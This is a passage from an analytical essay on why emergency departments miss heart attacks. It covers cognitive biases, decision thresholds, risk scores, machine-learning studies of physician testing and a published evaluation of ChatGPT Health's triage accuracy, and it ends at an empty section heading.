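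Lembitz is drawing on experience rather than a count of cases, and he has a professional interest in cases that insurers can defend. But his account fits the objection that most of Christenson's missed patients probably had only unstable angina at their first visit. Such a case might still count as a failure of judgement, because the doctor could have taken a fuller history or worked out a risk score, but the doctor didn't overlook a heart attack that was visible in the record.

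### Anchoring on the first label

Records of missed cases can show that a doctor made a mistake, but not what the doctor was thinking. To study doctors' thinking, researchers have looked for situations in which similar patients get different treatment for no good medical reason.

Anchoring, the habit of giving too little weight to evidence that comes after a first impression, is one of the most popular explanations. Ly, Shekelle and Song tested it in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (2023), which studied a different emergency, a blood clot in the lung. They used records of 108,019 visits to US veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018. Every patient already had heart failure and had come in short of breath, which both heart failure and a clot can cause. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse typed a reason for the visit. This was usually something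 like "shortness of breath", but in 4.1 percent of visits the nurse also mentioned heart failure.

After adjusting for differences between patients and comparing visits to the same physician, the researchers found that doctors tested for a clot in 8.8 percent of visits when the note mentioned heart failure and 13.4 percent when it didn't. When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors who did test for a clot took about 15 minutes longer to do it, and doctors ordered more blood tests for heart failure. They diagnosed a clot during 0.08 percent of these visits and 0.23 percent of the others. Yet within 30 days the proportion with a diagnosed clot was almost the same, at 1.2 and 1.1 percent. The mention of heart failure seems to have been no guide to who had a clot, but doctors tested about a third less often when they saw it.

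This has other possible explanations. Nurses did not add the label at random, and patients who had it tended to have more severe heart failure. Perhaps these patients told both the nurse and the doctor that their old trouble was back, and the doctor responded to them and not to the note. Records also leave out things a doctor can see, such as swelling in both legs. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?—Reply*, Ly and Song (2023) agreed with two critics that controlled experiments would be useful, and accepted that earlier research on anchoring had concentrated on numbers. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* explains that, in the original theory, even a random number can pull an estimate towards it. A note about heart failure, however, is relevant information, and a doctor ought to give it some weight.

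The figures also limit how much of the delay anchoring can explain. When the note did not mention heart failure, doctors still diagnosed only about a fifth of the clots during the visit (0.23 out of 1.1 percent). Some of the others may have formed later, but most of the delay had nothing to do with the mention of heart failure. Ly and colleagues think anchoring probably contributes little compared with other causes. They also couldn't tell whether the delays hurt anyone. Whalen (2024), in *Cognitive bias in the emergency department is a ubiquitous phenomenon*, likewise calls the effect on patient outcomes unknown.

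### The fortieth birthday

A cleaner natural experiment deals with heart disease directly. The risk of a heart attack rises gradually with age and does not jump at 40. But if doctors use "40 or over" as a shortcut for "could be the heart", a patient who turned 40 last week will get more attention than one who turns 40 next week. The two are otherwise nearly identical, so any sudden difference in their care must come from how doctors respond to the recorded age.

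The economist Stephen Coussens looked for this jump in more than five million patient records. According to Marginal Revolution's *Left Digit Bias in Medicine* (2023), patients just over 40 were almost 10 percent more likely to be tested for a heart attack than those just under. *Heuristic thinking in the workplace* (Shurtz, 2022) reports that Coussens also found patients just over 40 were 20 percent more likely to be diagnosed with ischaemic heart disease, and that doctors missed fewer cases.

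The second result is important because the additional tests found disease, so doctors must have been overlooking some of it in the slightly younger group. If only testing had jumped, doctors might have been right about the 39-year-olds and wasted tests on the 40-year-olds. The finding is about as close as the evidence comes to showing a mental shortcut causing missed heart disease.

Shurtz's own study helps to explain when doctors rely on such shortcuts. He examined visits to 11 primary care clinics in the Jerusalem area around birthdays when patients turned an age ending in zero. Doctors ordered basic tests for other doctors' patients more often just after the birthday than just before it, by 4.5 percentage points in a simple comparison of the surrounding weeks. For their own patients, there was no clear change. The difference between the two groups was not highly significant, and the added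 tests had no visible effect on later treatment. Still, it makes sense that doctors rely on age when they know little else about a patient, and emergency doctors are nearly always in that position.

The birthday effect can't account for many missed heart attacks on its own, because few heart attack patients are close to 40. The average age of McCarthy's 20 missed patients was 60. Coussens's result is better evidence that doctors use crude rules than that this particular rule causes most of the misses.

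### Why people miss rare things

A third proposed mechanism comes from laboratory experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target among distracting objects. Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. They missed more because they had come to expect that the target wouldn't be there, not because it was harder to see.

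The effect can be extreme. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same weakness even in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and notes that researchers have had trouble reducing it.

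Psychologists have several explanations for why people miss rare targets. People who rarely see a target give up searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, points out that rarity usually lowers false alarms as well as correct detections, as one would expect if people were demanding stronger evidence and not just seeing less. Attention may also drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10 or 50 percent of trials and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Some laboratory misses are only hasty responses, which people can correct if allowed to change their last answer.

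It is uncertain how far this applies to chest pain. A doctor who spends an hour on a patient, with help from a nurse and a laboratory, has a very different task from a volunteer glancing at hundreds of images. Heart attacks also aren't especially rare among people with chest pain, at roughly one in ten. The comparison is closer for someone reading a pile of ECGs, few of which show ST elevation, and for patients in whom doctors hardly expect a heart attack, such as the younger women in Pope's study. But nobody has shown that rarity caused those misses.

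### When one danger hides another

Being alert to heart attacks can lead clinicians to miss another condition. A tear in the aorta can cause the same sudden chest pain, and even the same ECG changes, but needs different treatment. The anti-clotting drugs that help in a heart attack can make a tear worse.

*A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome is associated with ischaemic ECG* (Schönbeck, Björkelund and colleagues, 2025) covers 630,275 visits to eight Swedish emergency departments in 2017 and 2018. Among these were 98 patients with a tear or similar damage to the wall of the aorta, or about one in every 6,400 visits. The departments missed 16 of them, or 16 percent. "Missed" has a wider meaning here than it usually does for heart attacks, since only two of the 16 went home. The other 14 were admitted to hospital without a scan that could have shown the damage. The median time to diagnosis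 was 19 hours for the missed patients and two hours for the others.

Doctors initially suspected acute coronary syndrome in seven of the 16 missed cases, but in at most one of the 82 cases they caught. ST elevation or depression was also more common in the missed group. In the detailed results, 7 of 13 missed patients with an ECG had it, against 11 of 81 in the other group, though the abstract reports a smaller difference (43 against 15 percent). Raised troponin did not differ significantly between the groups, so Schönbeck and colleagues suspect that the ECG misled doctors more than troponin did.

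One patient, over 70 and with a history of aortic aneurysm, had sudden chest pain that spread to the back. The ECG showed non-specific changes and the troponin was raised. Doctors suspected a coronary problem and took 19 hours to reach a diagnosis. Another patient, over 40, had chest pain and low blood pressure but a normal ECG and troponin. Six hours later the pain grew worse, and a new ECG showed the pattern of an ST-elevation heart attack. Doctors examined the coronary arteries and found a tear in the aorta, but the patient's heart stopped before they could treat it.

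The pattern also appears outside Sweden. Asouhidou and Asteri (2009) found in *Acute aortic dissection* that doctors at a Greek hospital had initially misdiagnosed 15 of 49 patients with a torn aorta, 12 of them as having heart attacks. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* uses the same error, mistaking a torn aorta for a heart attack, as its example of anchoring.

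Yet suspecting the heart first is usually sensible. *A Novel Tool for Distinguishing Type A Acute Aortic Syndrome* gives the yearly incidence of these aortic emergencies as 3 to 16 per 100,000 people, against 200 for heart attacks, which makes heart attacks between 12 and 67 times as common. A doctor who sees chest pain and ST changes and suspects a heart attack will nearly always be closer to the truth than one who suspects the aorta. When doctors do make an error, it is to stop looking after a good first guess. The known aneurysm was a strong reason to keep looking in the patient over 70, but the first tests gave doctors much less reason to do so in the patient over 40.

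### Signs that look obvious afterwards

Hindsight bias makes it easy to feel that the doctors in these cases should have known. Once people know how something turned out, they overestimate how predictable it was. A reviewer who knows that a patient had a torn aorta will notice the back pain, but the doctor on duty had seen many other people with back pain, and nearly all of them had something else. To show that a sign should have changed the decision, a researcher has to find out how often it appears in patients who turn out to be fine.

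Schönbeck's team could not do this. They calculated that a standard risk score, combined with a blood test, would have recommended a scan for 55 of the 59 aortic patients who had enough information on file. But the study identified only people who had the condition, so it can't show how many of the other 630,000 visits would also have led to a scan.

The studies by Ly and Coussens are less exposed to this problem because they compare groups of patients whose doctors did not yet know the outcome, rather than starting with a missed case and working backwards. But they can't show how many missed heart attacks come from biases of this kind.

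McCarthy and colleagues did collect a comparison group, and it supports different conclusions about the two errors they identified. They took 100 patients who had gone home without a heart attack, matched to the missed patients by hospital and main symptoms. None of the 100 had ST elevation, compared with five of the 20 missed patients. So doctors had not learned to ignore this sign by repeatedly seeing it in harmless cases. With a sample of 100, though, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent, enough to cause a fair number of false alarms in a busy department. Doctors had also probably admitted many patients with harmless ST elevation as a precaution, which would have kept them out of the comparison group. Even so, overlooking ST elevation looks like a real error and not just one that seems obvious in retrospect.

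The diagnosis of ischaemic heart disease is different. Across the whole study, doctors sent 114 people home with that diagnosis. Seven were having heart attacks and 107 (94 percent) were not. Admitting all 114 would have meant about 15 unnecessary hospital stays for every heart attack caught. Whether the seven misses were errors therefore depends on how many unnecessary admissions are worth accepting to prevent one miss.

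## The view that some misses are the price of a workable threshold

Decision theory offers a rule for how many needless admissions are worth accepting to prevent one missed heart attack. By this rule, McCarthy's doctors were probably wrong to send home the seven heart attack patients they had diagnosed with ischaemic heart disease. By the same rule, though, even a department with perfect judgement would send home some people who were having heart attacks, because at some point the work-ups needed to find one more would do more harm than good. On this view, a low but persistent miss rate can reflect a sensible compromise.

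### When a work-up is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a patient is having a heart attack. Investigating further brings a benefit B if he is having one and a cost C if he isn't. The cost includes money, the risks of the tests and the bed he takes up. The expected benefit is pB and the expected cost is (1 − p)C, so the department should investigate when

pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C).

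If admitting a patient with a heart attack does 99 times as much good as a needless admission does harm, the threshold is 1 percent. A doctor who follows this rule will send home patients with a risk of 0.9 percent, and about nine in every thousand of them will be having heart attacks, even though the doctor has made no mistake. In McCarthy's study, admitting everyone with ischaemic heart disease would have been right if catching one heart attack is worth more than about 15 needless admissions, and few people would value it at less than that.

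The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed this approach, and in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) they extended it to imperfect tests. They derived two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without waiting for a test. Suppose a test detects a share s of real cases, wrongly flags a share f of healthy people and does harm t to everyone who has it. Treatment brings a benefit B to the sick and a harm H to the healthy. Testing then beats doing nothing when

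p > (fH + t) / (sB + fH).

The threshold therefore depends on the quality of the test. With B = 100, H = 5, t = 0.5 and s = 0.9, a test that wrongly flags 20 percent of healthy people is worth doing when the patient's risk is above 1.6 percent. If the test wrongly flags only 5 percent of them, the threshold falls to 0.8 percent. A patient with a 1 percent risk should have the second test but not the first.

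Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, applied the method to acute coronary syndrome and got a testing threshold of 2.0 percent. They also wrote a program that estimates a patient's risk by finding earlier patients with the same eight features, such as age group, sweating and certain ECG changes. For a 41-year-old Black woman who was not sweating and had no history of heart disease or ECG changes, it found 439 matches, four of whom had had acute coronary syndrome, so her estimated risk was 0.9 percent.

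Kline and colleagues then tried the program on 7,059 new patients at two US hospitals, of whom 601 had acute coronary syndrome within 30 days. It placed 1,670 patients below the threshold, and 28 of those (1.7 percent) had the syndrome. A department that followed the program would have spared about a quarter of the patients without the syndrome further tests and missed 4.7 percent of the cases. That miss rate is within the range follow-up studies have measured in ordinary practice. But Kline defined cases broadly, including any death within 30 days and any procedure to open or bypass an artery. Of the 348 patients who had heart attacks, the program placed only one below the threshold.

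### Two overlapping curves

The miss rate depends on both the risk threshold and how well the evidence separates the sick from the healthy. Suppose a department combines everything it knows about a patient into one score. The scores of healthy patients form a bell curve, and the scores of patients having heart attacks form another of the same width, with a mean 2.5 standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation measures the width of a curve, and about two-thirds of scores fall within one standard deviation of the mean.) The department chooses a cutoff score and investigates everyone above it.

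Missing only 3 percent of heart attacks requires a threshold 1.88 standard deviations below the mean for heart attack patients. That threshold is only 0.62 standard deviations above the mean for healthy patients, so it also flags about 27 percent of them. Missing only 0.5 percent requires a threshold slightly below the healthy mean, which flags about 53 percent of healthy patients.

| Heart attacks missed | Healthy patients flagged, means 2.5 apart | Healthy patients flagged, means 3.5 apart |
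|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 3% |
| 3% | 27% | 5% |
| 1% | 43% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 53% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 72% | 34% |

In an invented group of 1,000 patients with 100 heart attacks, lowering the miss rate from 3 percent to 0.5 percent means investigating about 236 more healthy people to catch 2.5 more heart attacks, or about 94 people for each one. The change is just about worth making if catching a heart attack justifies 99 needless work-ups, but if it justifies only 50, the department should keep its current threshold. Kline's threshold of 2.0 percent gives a miss rate of 2.7 percent in the same group.

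A stricter rule moves the threshold, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A better test can reduce both by moving the curves for sick and healthy people further apart. If their means were 3.5 standard deviations apart, the department could cut its miss rate from 3 percent to 0.5 percent and still flag fewer healthy people than before.

### How much risk doctors accept

The formula depends on B and C, and doctors disagree about their values. Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013), in *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*, asked emergency clinicians how much risk they would accept in chest pain patients soon after discharge. A major adverse cardiac event usually means a death, a heart attack or a procedure to open or bypass an artery. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of the applicability of emergency department assessment*, cite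 a survey, apparently this one, in which nearly half of physicians found an event rate above 1 percent unacceptable and most rejected one above 2 percent.

*Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home* (Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues, 2021) reports stricter answers to the same question from people at a 2018 emergency medicine conference in Las Vegas. Of the 509 who answered, 47 percent would accept no more than one event in 1,000 patients, and only 29 percent would accept 1 to 2 percent. Later in 2018, the American College of Emergency Physicians published a guideline stating that most patients and providers would agree to a rate of 1 to 2 percent. The sample was self-selected, and respondents may have differed in how they understood "event", but their answers don't suggest a consensus.

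The "acceptable miss rate" in the surveys is a false omission rate, and the two rates differ greatly. The table below uses the first pair of curves, with one patient in ten having a heart attack, and counts every event as a heart attack.

| Accepted risk among people sent home | Heart attacks missed | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 56% |
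| 0.01% | 0.01% | 89% |

In this example, a doctor who accepts a seemingly careful 1 percent risk would miss 8 percent of heart attacks, while one who insists on 0.1 percent would have to investigate more than half of the healthy patients. Weinstock and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they argue that the miss rate in Pope's study was 0.17 percent, not 2 percent. They divide the 19 missed heart attacks by 10,689, which they describe as the number of patients discharged. That was the number of patients in the whole study, so their figure is a rate of misses per visit.

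Their case against extreme caution rests on the harm that a hospital stay can do. Patients who stay can develop blood clots, pneumonia or delirium, or fall and break a hip. Weinstock and colleagues cite an estimate that one in 164 admitted patients suffers a preventable event that contributes to their death. They also cite their own earlier study of 7,266 patients admitted with chest pain after two negative troponin tests and with no worrying ECG changes or vital signs. Only four of them, or about one in 1,800, had a heart attack, had a life-threatening heart rhythm or died during the stay. It is unfair to conclude from these two figures that admission is far more dangerous than going home, because the first covers hospital patients in general, most of whom are presumably much sicker than someone with normal tests. The second is better evidence, because it shows how few of these patients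 had an emergency for the hospital to catch.

Follow-up tests also carry risks. Cardiac catheterisation exposes the patient to radiation and can damage the kidneys or an artery, or cause a stroke. In *ACEP Clinical Policy*, a set of slides on the college's guideline, Tomaszewski notes that the improvement in miss rates has brought more false positives, longer stays and excessive testing.

A patient who catches pneumonia after a needless admission will rarely blame the emergency physician, whereas missed heart attacks are a leading cause of malpractice claims. A doctor who takes the risk of a lawsuit into account will therefore set a lower threshold for admission than the patient's interests justify. Weinstock's team cites a study by Brooker and colleagues in which 29 percent of chest pain patients would have avoided admission under an agreed miss rate of 1 to 2 percent.

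### What scores and rapid blood tests miss

Many departments now use a score to sort patients above or below a threshold. The most common is HEART, which stands for history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. Each item gets 0, 1 or 2 points. For example, a patient under 45 gets 0 points for age, one aged 45 to 64 gets 1, and anyone older gets 2. A total of 3 or less counts as low risk. According to Steinberg and Lee's *Non-ST Elevation Acute Coronary Syndromes*, the college's guideline puts the 30-day rate of major cardiac events in low-risk patients between 0 and 2 percent.

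The staff who saw Polevoi's 60-year-old patient could easily have given him a low score. He would have received one point for age and none for his normal troponin. Smoking and his father's early heart attack would have added one point for risk factors, or two if his high blood pressure counted as a third. If the staff gave no points for the pain, which they considered "atypical", or for the ECG, which they read as unremarkable, his total would have been 2 or 3. A doctor who found the story moderately suspicious and noticed the minor ECG changes would have reached 4 or 5. Two of the five items depend on the judgements that went wrong in his case, so the score could have repeated the error.

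*Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* cites a meta-analysis in which 1.6 percent of people with low HEART scores had an event. The score flagged 96.7 percent of those who had events, missing 3.3 percent, but it also flagged 53 percent of those who didn't. Among the paper's own patients, 5.2 percent of those who scored low had events, compared with 2.2 percent of those whom doctors discharged on ordinary judgement. When the researchers counted only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures, the rate under ordinary judgement fell to 0.5 percent, or five people in 926. Most of the events were planned procedures or scans that found a narrowed artery, which few patients would consider missed heart attacks.

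Another protocol, EDACS, combines a different score with an ECG and two troponin tests taken two hours apart. Wang and colleagues pooled 12 studies of EDACS covering 14,290 patients. The protocol classed 53 percent of them as low risk, and 0.89 percent of those had an event. It detected 97 percent of events and cleared 58 percent of the people who had none.

These results make it possible to estimate how far apart the two curves lie for each method, if the bell-curve picture is roughly right.

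| Method | Troponin tests | Cases missed | Healthy patients flagged | Distance between the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kline's matching program | none | 4.7% | 75% | 1.0 |
| HEART score | usually one | 3.3% | 53% | 1.8 |
| EDACS protocol | two | 3% | 42% | 2.1 |

The studies covered different patients and defined cases differently, so comparisons between them are approximate, but the methods that use more blood tests separate patients better. This improvement has mostly reduced false alarms, while the miss rate stays between 3 and 5 percent. That is what one would expect if the designers of these rules start with a tolerable number of misses and then try to investigate as few patients as they can.

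High-sensitivity troponin tests should reduce the overlap between the curves, because they detect much smaller amounts of the protein. Under the European Society of Cardiology's rapid protocol, clinicians take blood on arrival and again an hour later. They rule out a heart attack if the first level is very low, or if it is low and hardly changes. They rule one in if the first level is high or rises quickly. Everyone else goes into an "observe" group for more tests.

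Zhang, Cao and Ren (2025), in *Effectiveness of Rapid Rule-Out Strategy for Acute Coronary Syndrome*, applied this protocol to the records of 508 patients at a Chinese hospital. None of the 203 patients it ruled out had a diagnosed heart attack, and 42 of the 51 it ruled in did. But it put half of all the patients in the observe group, where 17 percent were having heart attacks. Its excellent results depend partly on leaving the difficult cases undecided. The study included only about 85 heart attacks, so finding none in the ruled-out group is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4 percent. It also counted heart attacks diagnosed during admission, a weak check on the four-fifths of ruled-out patients who weren't admitted.

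Hospitals apply these methods very differently. The Trainee Emergency Research Network (2025), in *Acute coronary syndrome rule-out strategies in the emergency department*, studied 8,563 patients at 94 UK departments in spring 2023. Some departments allowed a single very low troponin result to rule out a heart attack no matter how recently the pain had begun, while others required a wait of up to 12 hours. Guidelines at 42 sites included the HEART score. Yet at sites whose guideline included any risk score, staff recorded no score for 77.5 percent of patients. Nearly half of all the patients in the study went home after one troponin test. A published miss rate for a score or protocol may therefore be a poor estimate of the miss rate in a department that nominally uses it.

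Some patients have heart attacks after discharge that no threshold could have caught. *Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management*, published in August 2026, includes a check on 12,853 visits that ended in discharge after a short period of observation. In 25 of them (0.20 percent), the patient had acute coronary syndrome or a cardiac arrest within 30 days. Seven of these patients had an ST-elevation heart attack 3 to 29 days after going home, all with ECG changes that were absent at the first visit. The researchers think these attacks probably reflect later progression of the disease. If so, there was no heart attack to find at the first visit, and an emergency department could have prevented the later ones only by treating the underlying disease.

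### Over-testing and under-testing at once

The threshold view explains why some misses would remain even if doctors estimated risk as well as the evidence allows, but it doesn't show that doctors estimate risk that well. A department can have a 3 percent miss rate because it balances misses against unnecessary investigations well, or because it sorts patients badly and compensates by investigating far too many.

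Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found a way to tell the two apart. Their study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022, covers 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested patients within ten days of 2.9 percent of visits, using either a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion, or a catheterisation. Of these tests, 14.6 percent were positive, meaning that they led to bypass surgery or a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open.

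The researchers trained a machine learning model on three-quarters of the patients to predict who would test positive, using 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived, including past diagnoses, laboratory results and the main symptom. They then compared its predictions for the remaining patients with what the doctors had done. A doctor who estimates risk correctly but likes to test, perhaps because tests bring in money, will test too many low-risk patients but won't leave high-risk patients untested. A doctor who makes both errors must be ranking patients wrongly.

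Doctors tested many low-risk patients and left many high-risk patients untested. Among tested patients, about 1 percent of the tenth whom the model rated lowest had a positive test, against 55 percent of the highest tenth. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that 62 percent of tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life gained, a common limit for good value. Doctors tested only 38 percent of patients in the highest-risk group.

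A disagreement with the model doesn't prove the doctors wrong, because they could see the patient and the ECG, and the model had data from neither. Taken literally, the model's predictions imply that testing the high-risk untested patients would have produced 2,738 positive tests, ten times as many as doctors found in that part of the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this implausible. When they added ECG tracings for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients, so the doctors clearly had information that the model lacked.

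The researchers judged outcomes among untested patients against a limit of 2 percent, because widely used clinical rules treat a 30-day risk above that as grounds to consider testing. Among all untested patients, 1.1 percent had an adverse cardiac event or died within 30 days. In the highest-risk group the figure was 15.6 percent. That group made up only 0.15 percent of the untested, or no more than about 90 visits and 14 events, but even the lower end of the confidence interval would be around 9 percent. The doctors also don't seem to have spotted the danger and decided that these patients were too frail to treat. Among high-risk patients who had neither further testing nor an ECG, 4.3 percent had an event.

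The study also includes a natural experiment. Staff on some triage shifts send more patients for testing than staff on others, and patients don't choose their shift. Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no clear difference to health. But among the highest-risk fifth, the death rate over the next year was about 2.5 percentage points lower, or roughly a third, for those who arrived on a high-testing shift.

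That effect is suspiciously large. In the paper's example of a Monday evening, a high-risk patient has a 19.9 percent chance of being tested on the highest-testing shifts and 16.8 percent on the lowest. Three extra tests per 100 patients can't plausibly prevent two or three deaths. Another estimate in the paper gives a much wider gap, 32.3 percent against 5.8 percent, but that would still mean one life saved for about every 11 extra tests. Either chance has inflated the result, or staff on the highest-testing shifts do other things that help very sick patients. The direction of the effect supports the claim that patients are under-tested, but its size shouldn't carry much weight.

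The 30-day events also include deaths from any cause, and a heart attack three weeks later may not have been under way at the visit. The 2 percent limit favors the argument too, because the researchers' own cost calculations suggest that testing is good value only when the event rate is at least 3.4 percent. But they could see non-fatal events only if the patient returned to the same hospital system, so they probably missed some. They also counted a test as positive based on the treatment that followed, so the measure depends partly on cardiologists' habits, and some of those stents may have done no good. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that over-treatment would make tests look more useful than they were, and so hide over-testing.

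The data also come from one hospital and predate US regulators' 2017 clearance of the first high-sensitivity troponin test. The researchers repeated the analysis on 4.4 million Medicare visits and again found both errors, but they had no ECGs or blood results to check what doctors had suspected. Later survey data are compatible with poor targeting. *Cardiac Biomarker Testing Underutilized in US Emergency Departments* (Iapoce, 2025) covers a national sample of visits from 2014 to 2022. About two-thirds of the patients who had a blood test for heart damage had no chest pain, and about three-quarters of those with chest pain had no such test. But the survey doesn't show which tests were appropriate, and some patients with chest pain may have had an obvious injury or infection.

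The model that best predicted whom the doctors would test used 49 variables, whereas the best model of actual risk used 224. The doctors gave roughly the right weight to most of the factors they considered, but they neglected much of the detail in old laboratory results and vital signs. They also gave chest pain too much weight, and were 16 percentage points more likely to test a patient who had it than one at the same predicted risk who did not. This pattern fits the judgement view better than the threshold view, and it suggests that some patients without chest pain go untested for no good reason.

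It also matters to anyone who hopes to fix the problem with a stricter or looser rule. Doctors on low-testing shifts tested the lowest-risk patients 87 percent less often than doctors on high-testing shifts did, and the highest-risk patients 82 percent less often, so they tested fewer patients without choosing any better which ones to test. More experienced doctors did choose better, testing fewer low-risk patients and more high-risk ones, although other differences between doctors that go along with experience may explain this.

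In his slides for *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*, Obermeyer estimates that the hospital should ideally cut 62 percent of its existing tests and add new ones equal to 16 percent of the current total, which would reduce testing by almost half. If the estimates are even roughly right, the hospital could have caught more heart attacks while testing fewer people, so some of its misses were not necessary for a workable threshold. Other misses would remain, because 1.6 percent of tested patients in the lowest-risk fifth still had a blockage that doctors went on to treat, and a hospital that followed the model's advice would have stopped testing for it.

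## The view that AI triage will miss the same kind of patient

The doctors in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study gave chest pain too much weight and old test results too little. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could easily do the same. It learns from text, and text about emergencies focuses on standard symptoms such as crushing chest pain, a drooping face or a throat swelling shut. Dangerous cases that look mild probably take up much less of it. In an opinion column, *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) complains that AI systems can be good at finding someone at risk of a heart attack but fail the woman who says she feels "just off".

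If this is right, AI triage would be a poor backup for doctors, because it would catch the patients they already catch and miss many of those they send home.

### A test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks, the company reported that about 40 million people a day were using it, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the New York hospital system Mount Sinai. Mount Sinai researchers ran the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health.

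For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added vital signs, examination findings and test results. They entered each of the 60 versions 16 times, changing the patient's race and sex, and adding or leaving out an obstacle to getting care and a friend's opinion of the symptoms, which produced 960 responses.

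For each response, the program had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct level from clinical guidelines. They settled on one level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were borderline cases.

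For cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It was right in 93 percent of responses to cases that could wait weeks and 77 percent of responses to cases that needed a doctor within a day or two. It was right in only 35 percent of responses to cases that could be handled at home, and every error was advice to see a doctor needlessly. It was right in 31 of 64 responses to emergencies (48 percent), and in the other 33 (52 percent) the advice was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

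The explanations given with these answers are the best evidence for the view. In one scenario, a 36-year-old with asthma had been wheezing for 12 hours despite four doses of a rescue inhaler. The patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, which is a warning sign because someone breathing hard should be clearing it. One response described this as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then played it down. Others noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy says in the press release that the program did well with textbook emergencies but struggled where "the danger is not immediately obvious". The doctors in McCarthy's study made a similar error when they diagnosed ischaemic heart disease in seven people who were having heart attacks and sent them home anyway.

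### How much rests on two emergencies

The 52 percent figure comes from only two emergencies, the asthma attack and a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. A peer reviewer objected to this, and the researchers added four textbook emergencies, including a tear in the aorta with sudden, tearing chest pain that spread to the back.

| Emergency | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only |
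|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Across all six emergencies, the under-triage rate was 17 percent (33 of 192). That isn't a better estimate than 52 percent, because both figures depend on which emergencies the researchers happened to write. The 16 versions of each vignette add little information, since most of the changes made no difference to the answer. The same reviewer remarked that the program was not really being tested 960 times. In these data, ChatGPT Health nearly always under-triaged one asthma patient and sometimes under-triaged one patient with diabetes. The contrast with textbook emergencies fits the view, but it compares two scenarios with four, and the researchers ran the extra four more than two weeks later, possibly on an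 updated model.

None of the vignettes described a heart attack. The closest described new chest pain on exertion, which the physicians said a doctor should see within 24 to 48 hours. The only other heart case with a single right answer described harmless palpitations, and the answer was home care. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in none of its 64 responses to these two cases and too much in 22. Only the 32 chest pain responses could have shown too little urgency, because home care was already the lowest level. The supplement's totals imply that 30 of those 32 were correct and the other two sent the patient to the emergency department. This is mildly reassuring about chest pain, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT Health would handle a heart attack that feels like indigestion.

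### A friend's opinion

The study's other widely quoted number is an odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of telling ChatGPT Health what a friend thought of the symptoms. The friend either said it was nothing serious or raised a false alarm. In borderline cases, the recommendation differed from its usual level in 8 of 240 responses (3.3 percent) without such a remark and 32 of 240 (13.3 percent) with one.

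Those percentages give a simple odds ratio of about 4.5. The published odds ratio is higher because it compares responses to the same vignette, and responses were much easier to sway on some vignettes than on others. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6.

This effect is real, but it did little harm here. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In cases with a single right answer where the patient needed a doctor within two days, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency slightly less often with a remark (13.4 percent) than without one (17.9 percent), though the difference could be due to chance.

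Irrelevant information also changed the program's suicide warnings, but not in a consistent direction. In one scenario the patient had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no test results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal blood results, which don't indicate suicide risk. In another scenario the banner appeared more often with test results than without them. Across seven scenarios, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no consistent relation between the banner and how serious the case was.

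The program's stated confidence would not have helped a user spot its errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues told a reviewer that it averaged 79.3 percent for correct answers and 76.1 percent for wrong ones. Among responses to the same vignette, they found no significant link between confidence and accuracy, although their data did not rule out a moderate one.

### What happens when the answer format changes

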